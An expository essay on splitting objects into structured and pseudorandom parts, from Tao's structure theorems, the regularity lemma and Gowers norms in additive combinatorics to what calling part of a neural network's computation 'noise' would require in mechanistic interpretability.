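# Splitting neural network computation into structure and randomness

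## Structured, random and mixed objects, in mathematics and in neural networks

In additive combinatorics, mathematicians look for patterns, such as evenly spaced runs of numbers, in large sets they know very little about. Many proofs in the field begin by splitting the set into a structured part, which is built from a few simple pieces, and a pseudorandom part. A theorem guarantees that the pseudorandom part has almost no effect on the number of patterns, so mathematicians can drop it and work with the structured part alone.

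Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, make a similar-looking split, describing part of a network's computation as mechanism and setting the rest aside as noise. Usually they have no theorem that justifies treating the rest as noise. Whether anything else could justify it is an open question, and the answer depends on what "structure" and "noise" mean in each field.

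### Odd numbers, coin flips and primes

The odd numbers are a structured set. One short rule generates all of them, so anyone who knows that 101 is in the set can infer that 103 is too. We can make a random set by tossing a coin for every whole number and keeping the number if the coin lands heads. Knowing whether 101 was kept then gives no information about 103. The primes, the numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, are a mixture of structure and randomness. All primes after 2 are odd, which is structure, but they look scattered among the odd numbers, with some long gaps and some short ones.

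In *The dichotomy between structure and randomness*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2006) described structured and pseudorandom objects as opposites that need very different tools, with hybrids in between.

The word is "pseudorandom" because no chance is involved in the primes. Tao explained the point on Brian Keating's podcast, in Into the Impossible's *Terry Tao*: a computer that regenerated the primes would produce the same set every time, while a new round of coin tosses would produce a new set. An object is pseudorandom if it has almost no correlation with any member of a stated class of tests. The class matters, since an object can pass one class and fail another. Among the examples in Tao's lecture is the set of whole numbers n for which √2·n² lies within 1/200 of a whole number. About one number in a hundred qualifies. Tested by pairs, the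 set looks like the work of a heavily biased coin: for any fixed gap L, the membership of n gives no information, in the long run, about the membership of n + L. Triples are another matter, because squares obey the identity

n² − 2(n + L)² + (n + 2L)² = 2L².

So once we know where √2·n² and √2·(n + L)² fall between whole numbers, we know where √2·(n + 2L)² falls. If the gap L makes 2√2·L² very close to a whole number, and n and n + L both belong to the set, n + 2L also belongs about half the time, compared with one time in a hundred for a set chosen by the coin.

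### Why mixed objects are the hard ones

Purely structured and purely random sets are both manageable, for opposite reasons. The standard illustration is Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, which says, roughly, that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions (runs of evenly spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. This is obvious for the odd numbers, since repeatedly adding 2 to any odd number gives a progression as long as you like. It is nearly as easy for a set chosen by tossing a coin for each whole number, because a given progression of k terms is included with probability 1/2ᵏ and there are infinitely many progressions to try. But the theorem covers every dense set, and Tao points out in *The Dichotomy Between Structure and Randomness, Arithmetic Progressions, and the Primes* that the main difficulty in all the known proofs is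 that the set could lie at either extreme or anywhere between them.

Treating a mixed set as purely structured or purely random gives wrong numbers. One of the hybrids in Tao's lecture is a random fiftieth of the even numbers, which contains one whole number in a hundred. A random three-term progression would lie inside a purely random set of that density one time in a million. The true rate for the hybrid is two in a million. A progression is all even one time in four, because its starting point and its step must both be even, and each of the three terms is then kept with probability 1/50, which gives 1/4 × 1/125,000 = 1/500,000. Ignoring the randomness causes a far larger error, because the even numbers contain 125,000 times as many progressions as the hybrid.

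The primes show the same effect. Near a large number N, about one number in log N is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. A coin-flip set that sparse would contain roughly N²/(4(log N)³) three-term progressions below N. Johannes van der Corput found a formula for the true count in the primes, which is about 1.32 times as large. Divisibility accounts for the whole excess. The absence of even numbers doubles the count, the absence of multiples of 3 reduces it by a quarter, and each larger prime makes a smaller correction.

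A mixed object therefore needs more than one set of tools. *Structure and Pseudorandomness* (Corfield, 2007) quotes Tao's advice to use algebra and geometry for the structured component, analysis and probability for the pseudorandom one, and further methods to separate the two. General theorems guarantee that this separation exists for very broad classes of object, but they do not, on their own, identify the structured part of a particular object. To get an exact count like van der Corput's, a mathematician has to know precisely what that part is.

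It can also be extremely hard to prove that what remains after removing the obvious structure is pseudorandom. Tao's 2006 lecture gave the Riemann hypothesis as one form of the conjecture that the primes behave randomly once we allow for divisibility. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to N differs from its smooth prediction by not much more than √N, which is about how far a tally of N coin tosses strays from its expected value. The hypothesis is now a theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 20 November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the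 proof.

That settles how closely the primes follow one kind of random behaviour, but not how neighbouring primes are spaced. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. One would expect the same of a random set with the density of the primes, and Tao told Into the Impossible that the conjecture was very likely true but unproved. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, reported in September on a controversy over a record connected with the conjecture. Mathematicians can sometimes prove results about the primes without first determining how random they are, as Ben Green and Tao did when they proved that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length.

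### What a neural network contains

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers, the weight matrix, and then applies a simple operation to each result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The entries of the table are the weights. The list a layer produces on a given input is its activation, and each position in that list is a neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces, and the final list gives a score for each possible next piece.

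Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous number of examples to improve the network's predictions. This gives the developers a working program whose method they did not design and cannot simply read from the weights.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network, which is to know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. In reverse engineering, one of the field's main approaches, researchers break the network into parts, hypothesise what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

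Choosing the parts is already a problem. Sharkey and colleagues describe evidence that single neurons, the obvious candidates, seem to respond to several kinds of thing, and that attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) are no easier to interpret. So researchers often look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activation is an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a feature is present to the extent that the arrow points in that feature's direction. A circuit is a group of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out a recognisable piece of the computation.

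A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature includes a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If two directions have an overlap of 0.05, measured as the dot product of unit vectors, a feature active at strength 10 adds 0.5 to the reading of the other.

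### What would justify calling something noise

Neural networks are likely to be mixed objects because the data they train on is mixed. In the same podcast interview (also transcribed in *Terence Tao*, 2025), Tao said that an undergraduate could understand the mathematics needed to train and run a language model, but that no theory predicts which tasks the model will do well. He attributed this partly to the data. Probability theory can describe completely random strings of zeros and ones, and regular strings such as 101010 are also easy to describe. But English text is only partly predictable, and "we don't have good mathematics for partially structured objects." Tao compared this to physics, which has good theories of single molecules and of smooth bulk matter but not of the things in between, such as living cells.

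Combinatorialists in Tao's own field have proved a great deal about partially structured sets, which seems to conflict with this claim if taken literally. But they can choose which structures count (periodic waves, for example) and which quantity to study (the number of progressions, for example), and their theorems hold for that choice. Nobody has a comparable list of the structures in English text. The list would probably be no easier to write for a network trained on a large part of the English text in existence, though researchers do have the advantage of being able to examine the network's internals and intervene on them.

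Suppose a researcher writes an activation as the sum of a few dozen feature directions plus a remainder and calls the remainder noise, or keeps some simple part of a weight matrix and discards the rest. What would have to be true to justify this?

A remainder can be large and still barely affect how often a pattern occurs, as the random fiftieth of the even numbers shows. The set can be written as a function that equals 1 on its members and 0 elsewhere. The structured part is the function that equals 1/50 at every even number and 0 at every odd one, and the remainder is the difference between the two. By average squared size, the structured part makes up 2% of the set and the remainder 98%. Yet the structured part alone gives the correct rate of three-term progressions, one in 500,000, so it would be a mistake to discard it for being small. In a network, it can also be a mistake to discard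 a small remainder, since later layers can amplify it until it changes the output.

So the researcher needs reason to believe that the remainder hardly changes some stated quantity. In combinatorics, that quantity might be the number of progressions. In a network, it might be the probability of the next word, or whether the model refuses a dangerous request. A remainder that hardly changes one of these network quantities could easily change the other substantially.

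### Four things that "noise" can mean

Arguments about noise in networks also go wrong because "noise" can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

Sometimes "random" describes the data. A training set may contain mislabelled photographs, or a web page with a telephone number that no network could predict from the words around it. But a large enough network can memorise the number. The weights that store it then have a function, and deleting them would change what the network does, even though the number has no pattern.

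Noise can also mean the random values the weights had before training. Training changes these values but doesn't necessarily erase all trace of them, so a trained weight matrix may still contain much of its original randomness. This sense of noise is the closest to the coin-flip set. But because all the layers train together, one layer may have adapted to the particular random values in another, so the network may use weights that are random in origin.

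A third use of the word is for the error left over by a method. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The error is the difference between the activation and this approximation. It depends on the autoencoder as well as on the network being studied, so training a different dictionary on the same activations gives a different error. The error may also contain features that the dictionary missed. Calling it noise assumes that the method has found all the structure, which is what the researcher needs to show.

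Interference is different again, because it need not involve chance. Someone who knew every feature's direction and activation strength could calculate the interference exactly. It resembles noise only if the many small overlaps tend to cancel, as independent errors would. There is no guarantee that they do, since training shaped the directions and may have kept some overlaps because they help.

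## How any object is split into a structured and a pseudorandom part

We need a rule for splitting an object into structure and a remainder before we can ask whether the remainder is noise. Combinatorialists have one that works on almost any object, such as a set of whole numbers, a network of friendships or the activation of a neural network layer. It treats the object as a vector (a list of numbers) and uses only the vector's length and its overlap with other vectors.

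*Structure and randomness in combinatorics* (Tao, 2007) measures the overlap of two vectors f and v by their inner product ⟨f, v⟩, which is the average of the products of their corresponding entries. (Summing the products instead works equally well and is usual for activations.) The length of f, written ‖f‖, is the square root of ⟨f, f⟩. The split depends on a structured class S, a finite collection of vectors of length at most 1 that is chosen first. A vector is structured if it is a sum of a limited number of members of S, each multiplied by a coefficient of limited size. It is ε-pseudorandom if its inner product with every member of S lies between −ε and ε. Every vector of length at most 1 is the sum of a structured vector and an ε-pseudorandom vector, even if it is neither itself.

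### The greedy argument

Take any f of length at most 1 and pick a threshold ε. Call the remainder r, and let r equal f to begin with. If no member of S has an inner product with r larger than ε in size, stop. Otherwise choose a member v that does, and subtract from r its projection onto v, which is cv with c = ⟨r, v⟩/‖v‖². By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖r − cv‖² = ‖r‖² − ⟨r, v⟩²/‖v‖².

The inner product is larger than ε and the length of v is at most 1, so the squared length of the remainder falls by more than ε². We then test the new remainder against S in the same way, and repeat.

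The squared length starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so the loop must stop within 1/ε² steps. The structured part is the sum of the subtracted pieces, and the final r is ε-pseudorandom, because otherwise the loop would have continued. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so any v the loop uses must be longer than ε, which keeps the coefficient c between −1/ε and 1/ε.

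Every vector of length at most 1 is a sum of at most 1/ε² multiples of members of S, with coefficients no larger than 1/ε, plus an ε-pseudorandom remainder. This result is called the weak structure theorem. Its proof doesn't depend on the dimension of the space or the number of vectors in S. Combinatorialists call the squared length "energy", and arguments in which each step uses up part of a fixed amount of energy are common throughout their field. Signal engineers call the loop matching pursuit, and some sparse autoencoders run a version of it.

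### An example on eight points

The eight-point cube is the set of strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, so a function on it is a list of eight numbers. Here S is the set of eight characters, which play the role of waves. There is one character for each subset of the three positions. It equals +1 at strings with an even number of ones in those positions and −1 at strings with an odd number. Each character has length 1, and any two different characters have inner product 0. Every function is therefore a weighted sum of characters in exactly one way, and the coefficient of each character is the function's inner product with it.

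Suppose f has coefficient 0.8 on the character for the first position, 0.4 on the character for the second, and 0.1 on each of three others: the characters for the third position, the first two together, and all three together. Its squared length is 0.64 + 0.16 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.83. With ε = 0.2, the first step can subtract the 0.8 term, which reduces the squared length to 0.19. The second step subtracts the 0.4 term, which reduces it to 0.03. Every remaining coefficient is 0.1 or 0, which is below ε, so the loop stops after two steps. The guaranteed maximum is 1/ε² = 1/0.04 = 25 steps.

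| String | f | Structured part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 001 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| 010 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 011 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 101 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 110 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 111 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

A limit of 25 terms has no effect on a cube with only eight characters. But strings of 20 digits have 1,048,576 characters, and the limit for functions on them is still 25.

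The greedy argument keeps the list of terms in the structured part short by allowing the remainder to have small correlations, up to ε, with members of S. Projecting f onto the span of S, meaning the set of all combinations of its members, would make the remainder's inner product with everything in S exactly 0, but it would not limit the number of terms. The eight characters span every function on the cube, so the projection of f is f itself, with all five terms, and the remainder is zero, which means f hasn't been split. On strings of 20 digits, the "structured part" could have a million terms.

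### When members of S overlap

Characters are perpendicular to one another, but feature directions in neural networks overlap, and when directions overlap, the structured part can depend on where the loop starts. For example, let v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, and use the ordinary dot product as the inner product. The vector f = 0.5v + 0.5w = (0.8, 0.4) has inner product 0.8 with each of them, so the loop may start with either. With ε = 0.2, starting with v gives the structured part 0.8v + 0.32w, and starting with w gives 0.32v + 0.8w. Both remainders pass the test, but neither structured part recovers the coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 used to build f.

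Tao also proves an orthogonal version of the theorem, in which each step recomputes the coefficients by projecting f onto the span of all the members chosen so far. In this example, that recovers the coefficients 0.5 and 0.5. However, the limit on the coefficients is weaker, and they can become very large if the chosen members are nearly parallel. Re-projecting also corrects only the coefficients, not the choice of members. If S also contained the unit vector halfway between v and w, a single step could account for all of f. The theorem doesn't determine whether f would then consist of one feature or two.

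### The strong structure theorem

A second weakness is that the bound on the remainder's correlations depends on the size of the structured part. When the structured part has the maximum M = 1/ε² terms, the theorem guarantees only that these correlations are below 1/√M. Proofs tend to need correlations that are tiny compared with the complexity of the structured part, such as below 1/2ᴹ. Tao considers the theorem's guarantee too weak to be much use in applications. Gowers (2008), in *Decompositions, approximate structure, transference, and the Hahn-Banach theorem*, is equally dismissive of the simplest split into large and small wave coefficients.

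The strong structure theorem supplies this by allowing a third part. Choose a tolerance ε and any growth function F, such as F(M) = 2ᴹ. Then every f of length at most 1 is the sum of

- a structured part with at most M terms and coefficients no larger than M,
- a part that is 1/F(M)-pseudorandom, and
- an error of length at most ε,

where M stays below a limit that depends on F and ε but not on f or on the dimension.

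Gowers has a short proof for the case where S consists of perpendicular waves. He orders the coefficients of f from largest to smallest. The first m give the structured part, the next batch, up to position m′, gives the error, and the rest give the pseudorandom part. Since the squares of the coefficients add up to at most 1, every coefficient after position m′ is at most 1/√m′. Taking m′ = 4ᵐ makes this bound 1/2ᵐ, as required. If the error is longer than ε, he repeats the split with m′ in place of m. The error batches from different rounds do not overlap, so their squared lengths also add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε² of them can be longer than ε.

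The drawback is that m grows very fast. With F(M) = 2ᴹ and a loose tolerance of ε = 0.5, one of the first four batches must be short enough, because four longer ones would have a total squared length above 1. The successive values of m are 1, 4, 4⁴ = 256 and 4²⁵⁶, the last of which is about 10¹⁵⁴. At ε = 0.1 there can be a hundred rounds, and each raises 4 to the power of the previous value, producing a number called a tower of exponentials.

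The procedure may stop at once for an easy object. For example, the function on the eight-point cube meets these conditions with m = 1, because the batch with coefficients 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has length 0.42 and the remaining coefficient, 0.1, is well below 1/2.

For a general S, Tao reaches the same result by repeatedly applying the orthogonal version of the weak theorem with ever stricter thresholds, until one round extracts a piece short enough to serve as the error. This piece need not be pseudorandom. It can correlate with members of S much more strongly than 1/F(M), so ignoring it requires a different justification from ignoring the pseudorandom part.

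### Graphs and the regularity lemma

Szemerédi's regularity lemma, the best-known decomposition in combinatorics, follows from the strong theorem with a different choice of S. The lemma is about graphs, which are sets of vertices with edges between some pairs, such as people and their friendships. We can write a graph with n vertices as a function on pairs of vertices that equals 1 where there is an edge and 0 where there is none. S is then the set of all blocks. A block is a function defined by two sets of vertices, A and B, that equals 1 when the first vertex of the pair is in A and the second is in B, and 0 otherwise. The graph's inner product with a block is the number of edges from A to B divided by n².

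For example, 10,000 students might be split evenly between two schools, with any two being friends with probability 0.5 if they attend the same school and 0.1 if they do not. The structured part equals 0.5 on same-school pairs and 0.1 on the rest. It is the sum of three blocks, one with value 0.1 everywhere and one with value 0.4 within each school. The remainder has 57% of the squared length, but its inner product with every block is almost certainly at most about 4/√n, which is 0.04 for n = 10,000 students. *A tight lower bound for Szemerédi's regularity lemma* (Fox and Lovász, 2014) proves this bound for random graphs.

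In *Szemerédi's regularity lemma revisited*, Tao describes such hybrids in terms of information. Identifying one student among 10,000 takes a little over 13 bits, and all the bits for two students determine whether they are friends. If we may ask only one or two yes-or-no questions about each student separately, we can learn nearly everything such questions can reveal about the friendship by asking which school each student attends.

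The regularity lemma extends this idea to every large graph. For any ε, we can divide the vertices into groups of equal size, with a small leftover set, so that nearly every pair of groups looks like a random graph of some density. Precisely, for all but at most a fraction ε of the pairs, if we take at least a fraction ε of each group, the edge density between the two subsets is within ε of the density between the whole groups. The number of groups has an upper bound that depends only on ε.

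The derivation of the lemma starts from the structured part, which combines at most M blocks and so involves at most 2M sets of vertices. Sorting the vertices by which of these sets they belong to gives at most 2²ᴹ groups, and the structured part is constant on each pair of groups. (Tao then cuts the groups to equal size.) The pseudorandom part can shift the number of edges between two subsets by at most n²/F(M). Two groups may have only about n²/2⁴ᴹ pairs of vertices between them, so F must grow faster than 2⁴ᴹ for the shift to be negligible. The weak theorem cannot provide this. The error part is small on average, so it is small on most pairs of groups, and the lemma allows the other pairs as exceptions.

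The lemma would be false if it allowed no exceptions. Conlon and Fox (2011), in *Bounds for graph regularity and removal lemmas*, cite the half-graph as an example. It has two rows of n vertices, with an edge from the i-th vertex of the first row to the j-th vertex of the second whenever i ≤ j. However we divide the rows into groups, some pairs of groups straddle the line i = j, with edges on one side of it and none on the other.

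Applying the weak theorem to the same blocks gives a result that needs fewer groups and is very close to one by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan. It predicts the number of edges between any two sets of vertices to within εn². This is enough for some purposes, such as estimating the largest number of edges that can run between the two parts when the vertices are split in two. But at ε = 0.1 it gives no information about two sets that each contain less than 31% of the vertices, since there are fewer than 0.1n² pairs between them. Conlon and Fox prove that the number of groups must be exponential in 1/ε² in the worst case, but the groups come from overlaying only about 1/ε² sets, so the description remains short.

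### How large the bounds are

The full lemma gives a far larger bound. A tower of twos starts at T(1) = 2 and continues with T(k + 1) = 2 to the power T(k). Its first four values are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has nearly 20,000 digits.

Fox and Lovász bounded the number of rounds of splitting needed for a version of the lemma that limits total discrepancy. The discrepancy of a pair of groups is the largest gap between the number of edges joining a subset of one group to a subset of the other and the number the pair's density predicts. These discrepancies must sum to at most εn². The proof tracks the energy of a division into groups, which is the average squared density between the groups. If the total discrepancy is too large, splitting the groups along the subsets with the largest gaps raises the energy by at least 4ε². The energy can rise by at most 1/4 in total, so 1/(16ε²) rounds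 are enough.

That is only six rounds at ε = 0.1. But each group may need a separate cut for every other group, so one round can turn k groups into as many as k·2ᵏ⁺¹. Starting from a single group, the limit is 4 after one round, 128 after two, and about 9 × 10⁴⁰ after three of the six.

Gowers had earlier proved that some graphs really do need a tower-sized number of groups. Fox and Lovász proved that the height of the tower must grow in proportion to 1/ε², which matches the upper bound except for a constant factor. This rules out a general theorem in which the height grows more slowly. It is weak evidence about any particular graph, though. The graphs in the proof are special constructions, modelled on the successive splittings in the energy argument. The constant is also minute: the proven height is only 10⁻²⁶/ε², which does not even reach 1 until ε is down to 10⁻¹³. (Fox and Lovász made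 no serious attempt to improve the constant.)

Stronger versions of the lemma have even larger bounds. *Graph removal lemmas* (Conlon and Fox, 2012) describes one whose bound grows like the "wowzer" function, which goes 2, 4, 65,536 and then a tower of 65,536 twos. Mathematicians can sometimes get a smaller bound by not requiring a full decomposition. For example, the triangle removal lemma says that if a graph has few triangles, deleting a few edges will remove them all. The standard proof uses the regularity lemma and gives a tower whose height is a power of 1/ε. Jacob Fox found another proof that reduces the height to a multiple of log(1/ε).

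These large numbers are often tolerable in combinatorics, because the limits do not depend on n and n can be as large as we like. But a network layer has a fixed number of dimensions. If it has 10,000 neurons and S spans the space, 10,000 members of S are enough to write any activation exactly, so a limit of 10¹⁵⁴ terms tells us nothing new. The weak theorem is more useful at ε = 0.05, where it guarantees at most 400 directions for an activation scaled to length 1. At ε = 0.01 its limit is 10,000, which is no better than writing the activation exactly.

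### Both halves depend on S

For example, one function on strings of 20 binary digits equals +1 if the number of ones leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and −1 if the remainder is 2 or 3. Its inner product with each of the 1,048,576 characters is 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. If S is the set of characters and ε = 0.2, the greedy argument stops before its first step, so the structured part is zero and the whole function counts as pseudorandom.

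Suppose we also add to S every function that equals +1 or −1 according to whether some quadratic polynomial in the digits is even or odd. The earlier function is one of these, since its value depends on whether the number of *pairs* of ones is even or odd, so one step can remove it completely. Tao uses it to illustrate that enlarging S makes more vectors structured and fewer pseudorandom. S could even contain every test that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time.

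The weak theorem also doesn't require S to be a sensible choice. Suppose S consists of 100,000 random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and f is an activation of length 1. The inner products of f with these directions will almost certainly all be below 0.06. At ε = 0.2, the theorem therefore holds with nothing in the structured part and the entire activation in the remainder. The theorem guarantees that an activation can be split into a few directions from any dictionary and a pseudorandom remainder, so finding such a split does not show that the dictionary contains the right directions.

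It does not guarantee that the remainder is harmless either. It limits the remainder's inner products with members of S, which is enough when we only need those inner products, as when we count the edges between two sets of vertices. Any other quantity needs a separate argument, and sometimes none exists. Gowers mentions that small correlations do not control the number of distinct sums of two members of a set. The even numbers from 0 to 1,000 have 1,001 distinct sums. Adding the number 501 to the set changes the set's function at one place out of 1,001, so its inner product with any test whose values lie between −1 and 1 changes by at most 1/1,001, but the number of distinct sums rises to 1,502.

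## When the pseudorandom part can be ignored

Each question about an object needs its own proof that the pseudorandom part hardly changes the answer, called a negligibility result. In his 2006 lecture, Tao listed these results separately from the theorem that provides the split. Even questions that look very similar can need different negligibility results, such as those about three-term and four-term progressions.

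### Counting three-term progressions

Let A be a set containing a fraction δ of the hours on a clock with M hours, where M is odd. To study whole numbers up to N, mathematicians put them on a clock with more than 2N hours, so that no progression can wrap round. A starting point x and a step d give the progression x, x + d, x + 2d. If A were random, about δ³ of all pairs (x, d) would give a progression inside A. In *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers*, Peluse (2025) compares the true proportion with δ³ by writing A as a sum of waves.

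The wave of frequency ξ is the function e(ξx/M), where e(t) = e^{2πit} is the point on the unit circle after t full turns. The Fourier coefficient a(ξ) is the inner product of A with this wave, which is the sum of e(−ξx/M) over the members x of A, divided by M. At frequency 0, a(0) = δ. The squared sizes of all the coefficients also add up to δ. This is Pythagoras' theorem again, because the waves are perpendicular and the function that equals 1 on A and 0 elsewhere has squared length δ.

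Now write each of the conditions "x is in A", "x + d is in A" and "x + 2d is in A" as a sum of waves, and multiply the three sums together. A typical term contains the product of three waves,

e((ξ₁x + ξ₂(x + d) + ξ₃(x + 2d))/M) = e(((ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃)x + (ξ₂ + 2ξ₃)d)/M).

Over all x and d, this product averages to 0 unless both ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ and ξ₂ + 2ξ₃ are 0 on the clock, which forces ξ₁ = ξ₃ and ξ₂ = −2ξ₃. Only one sum survives:

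proportion of progressions in A = Σ a(ξ)² a(−2ξ).

The term with ξ = 0 is δ³. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient at a nonzero frequency. Every other term is at most c|a(ξ)|², and the values of |a(ξ)|² add up to at most δ, so

|proportion − δ³| ≤ cδ.

If δ = 0.3 and no nonzero coefficient exceeds 0.01, the proportion is within 0.003 of 0.027. The structured part is the constant 0.3. The remainder has 70% of the squared length of A, but dropping it changes the count by at most about 11%.

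A set with some large coefficients needs more waves in its structured part. Suppose we keep every wave whose coefficient is at least ε in size. There are at most δ/ε² of these. If we replace A with its structured part in each of the progression's three positions, one at a time, each replacement changes the count by at most εδ, so the total error is at most 3εδ.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on c when A contains no progressions except the trivial ones with d = 0. The proportion is then only δ/M, so c must be at least δ² − 1/M, which is about 0.09 for δ = 0.3 and a large clock. Klaus Roth's 1953 proof of the three-term case of Szemerédi's theorem depends on this step. A wave is nearly constant along suitable long progressions, so a set that correlates with a wave must be denser than average on one of them. Roth moved to that progression and repeated the argument. The density cannot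 rise above 1, so the process must stop at a progression on which A is random enough to contain three-term progressions.

Tao also gives a proof using the strong structure theorem. He finds progressions in the structured part by looking for steps d after which all its waves nearly return to their starting values. With m waves, the guaranteed share of such steps is exponentially small in m, so the weak theorem's limit on the remainder is not enough.

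### Why the same test fails for four terms

One might expect small Fourier coefficients to control four-term progressions too. Peluse's counterexample uses the quadratic wave e(x²/M), with M not divisible by 2 or 3. All its Fourier coefficients have size at most 1/√M, which is below 0.001 on a clock with 1,000,001 hours. But squares satisfy the identity

x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0.

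If we evaluate the functions e(x²/M), e(−3x²/M), e(3x²/M) and e(−x²/M) at x, x + d, x + 2d and x + 3d respectively, their product is 1 for every x and d. Its average is therefore 1, the largest value possible for functions with absolute value at most 1. Each function has almost no correlation with any linear wave.

The same thing happens with sets, such as the earlier set of whole numbers n for which √2·n² lies within 1/200 of a whole number. (Peluse uses a sparser version.) For some steps, the set contains far more three-term progressions than a random set of the same density would, and for others it contains fewer, but these differences cancel over all steps. Overall, one in a million three-term progressions lies in the set, as for a random set.

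For four terms they do not cancel. The identity means that the positions of √2·x², √2·(x + d)² and √2·(x + 2d)² between whole numbers determine the position of √2·(x + 3d)². If the first three terms are in the set, the fourth is too about 30% of the time (8/27), compared with 1% for a random set. So the set has about 30 times as many four-term progressions as its density predicts. A researcher who checked only three-term progressions would have good evidence that the set was random, but would greatly underestimate the number of four-term progressions.

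### Gowers norms

While proving Szemerédi's theorem in the late 1990s, Gowers introduced a series of stricter tests. Each begins by comparing a function with a shifted copy of itself. For a shift h, define

Δₕf(x) = f(x) × the complex conjugate of f(x + h).

For real functions, the conjugate makes no difference. To get the Gowers norm Uˢ, we apply this operation s times with independent shifts h₁, …, hₛ, average the result over x and all the shifts, and take the 2ˢ-th root. The U² norm is therefore computed from products of the values of f at the four corners of a parallelogram (x, x + h, x + k, x + h + k), and the U³ norm from products at the eight corners of a box.

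These norms detect polynomial waves because each comparison lowers the degree of the polynomial by one. Two comparisons reduce a linear wave to the constant 1, and three do the same to a quadratic wave. For a clock with 1,000,001 hours, the values are roughly as follows.

| Function | Largest Fourier coefficient | U² norm | U³ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear wave e(x/M) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic wave e(x²/M) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |
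| Random choice of +1 or −1 at each hour | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

By the first two tests the quadratic wave looks slightly more random than coin tosses do. The U³ norm separates them.

It also gives the missing negligibility result. For functions with values of size at most 1, the average of f₀(x)f₁(x + d)f₂(x + 2d)f₃(x + 3d) is no larger than the smallest of their four U³ norms. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality three times. Each application discards one function, using only the limit on its size, and multiplies each of the others by a shifted copy of itself. After three applications one function remains, at the eight corners of a box. For a set of density δ, Peluse gives the general bound

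|proportion of k-term progressions − δᵏ| ≤ (k − 2) × the Uᵏ⁻¹ norm of A − δ,

provided that M has no common factor with any of the numbers from 2 to k − 1.

This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.3, the expected proportion of four-term progressions is 0.0081, and the bound guarantees it to within 10% only if the U³ norm is about 0.0004 or less. Even the random function in the table has a norm of 0.2. Its norm tends to zero as M grows, but only like M^(−1/8). This makes the bound useful for theorems about arbitrarily large M, but much less useful for an object of fixed size.

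No single Uˢ norm controls the counts of progressions of every length. On the integers mod M, for large M, the cubic wave e(x³/M) has a tiny U³ norm but still distorts the count of five-term progressions, because the cubes of the five terms, weighted by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, sum to zero. The norms increase with s, so a function with a small Uˢ norm also has small lower-order norms.

### Inverse theorems

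A large Gowers norm shows that a function has some kind of structure but not which kind. For U², the structure is easy to identify. The fourth power of the norm equals the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients' magnitudes, which gives the simplest inverse theorem: if a function has size at most 1 and U² norm at least η, some Fourier coefficient has magnitude at least η². For instance, a norm of 0.1 guarantees a wave with a coefficient of magnitude at least 0.01.

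A large U³ norm does not force correlation with a quadratic wave, though that is the natural guess. In Peluse's counterexample, L is the whole-number part of √M, and we write each number as x + Ly, with digits x and y in base L. The function equals e(xy/L) when both digits are at most L/100, and 0 otherwise. As M grows, its U³ norm stays above a fixed positive value, while its correlation with every genuinely quadratic wave e((az² + bz)/M) tends to zero.

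The guess becomes correct if we widen the class of ordinary waves to include nilsequences. An ordinary wave tracks a point moving round a circle in equal steps and assigns a number to each position. A nilsequence does this with a point moving through a higher-dimensional space, built from a group of moves whose order can matter. The standard example of such a space uses 3 × 3 matrices with ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. A very slightly smoothed version of Peluse's base-L function comes from that space.

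The class of nilsequences is useful only with a limit on its complexity. Without one, every function on the numbers 1 to N is a nilsequence, because its values can be placed in order around a circle, 1/(N + 1) of a turn apart, and joined continuously. A point that moves by that fraction of a turn at each step then passes through the values in order. Correlation with a nilsequence would therefore reveal nothing, so the theorem has to limit the dimension and complexity of the space and how sharply the assigned numbers can change between nearby positions in the space.

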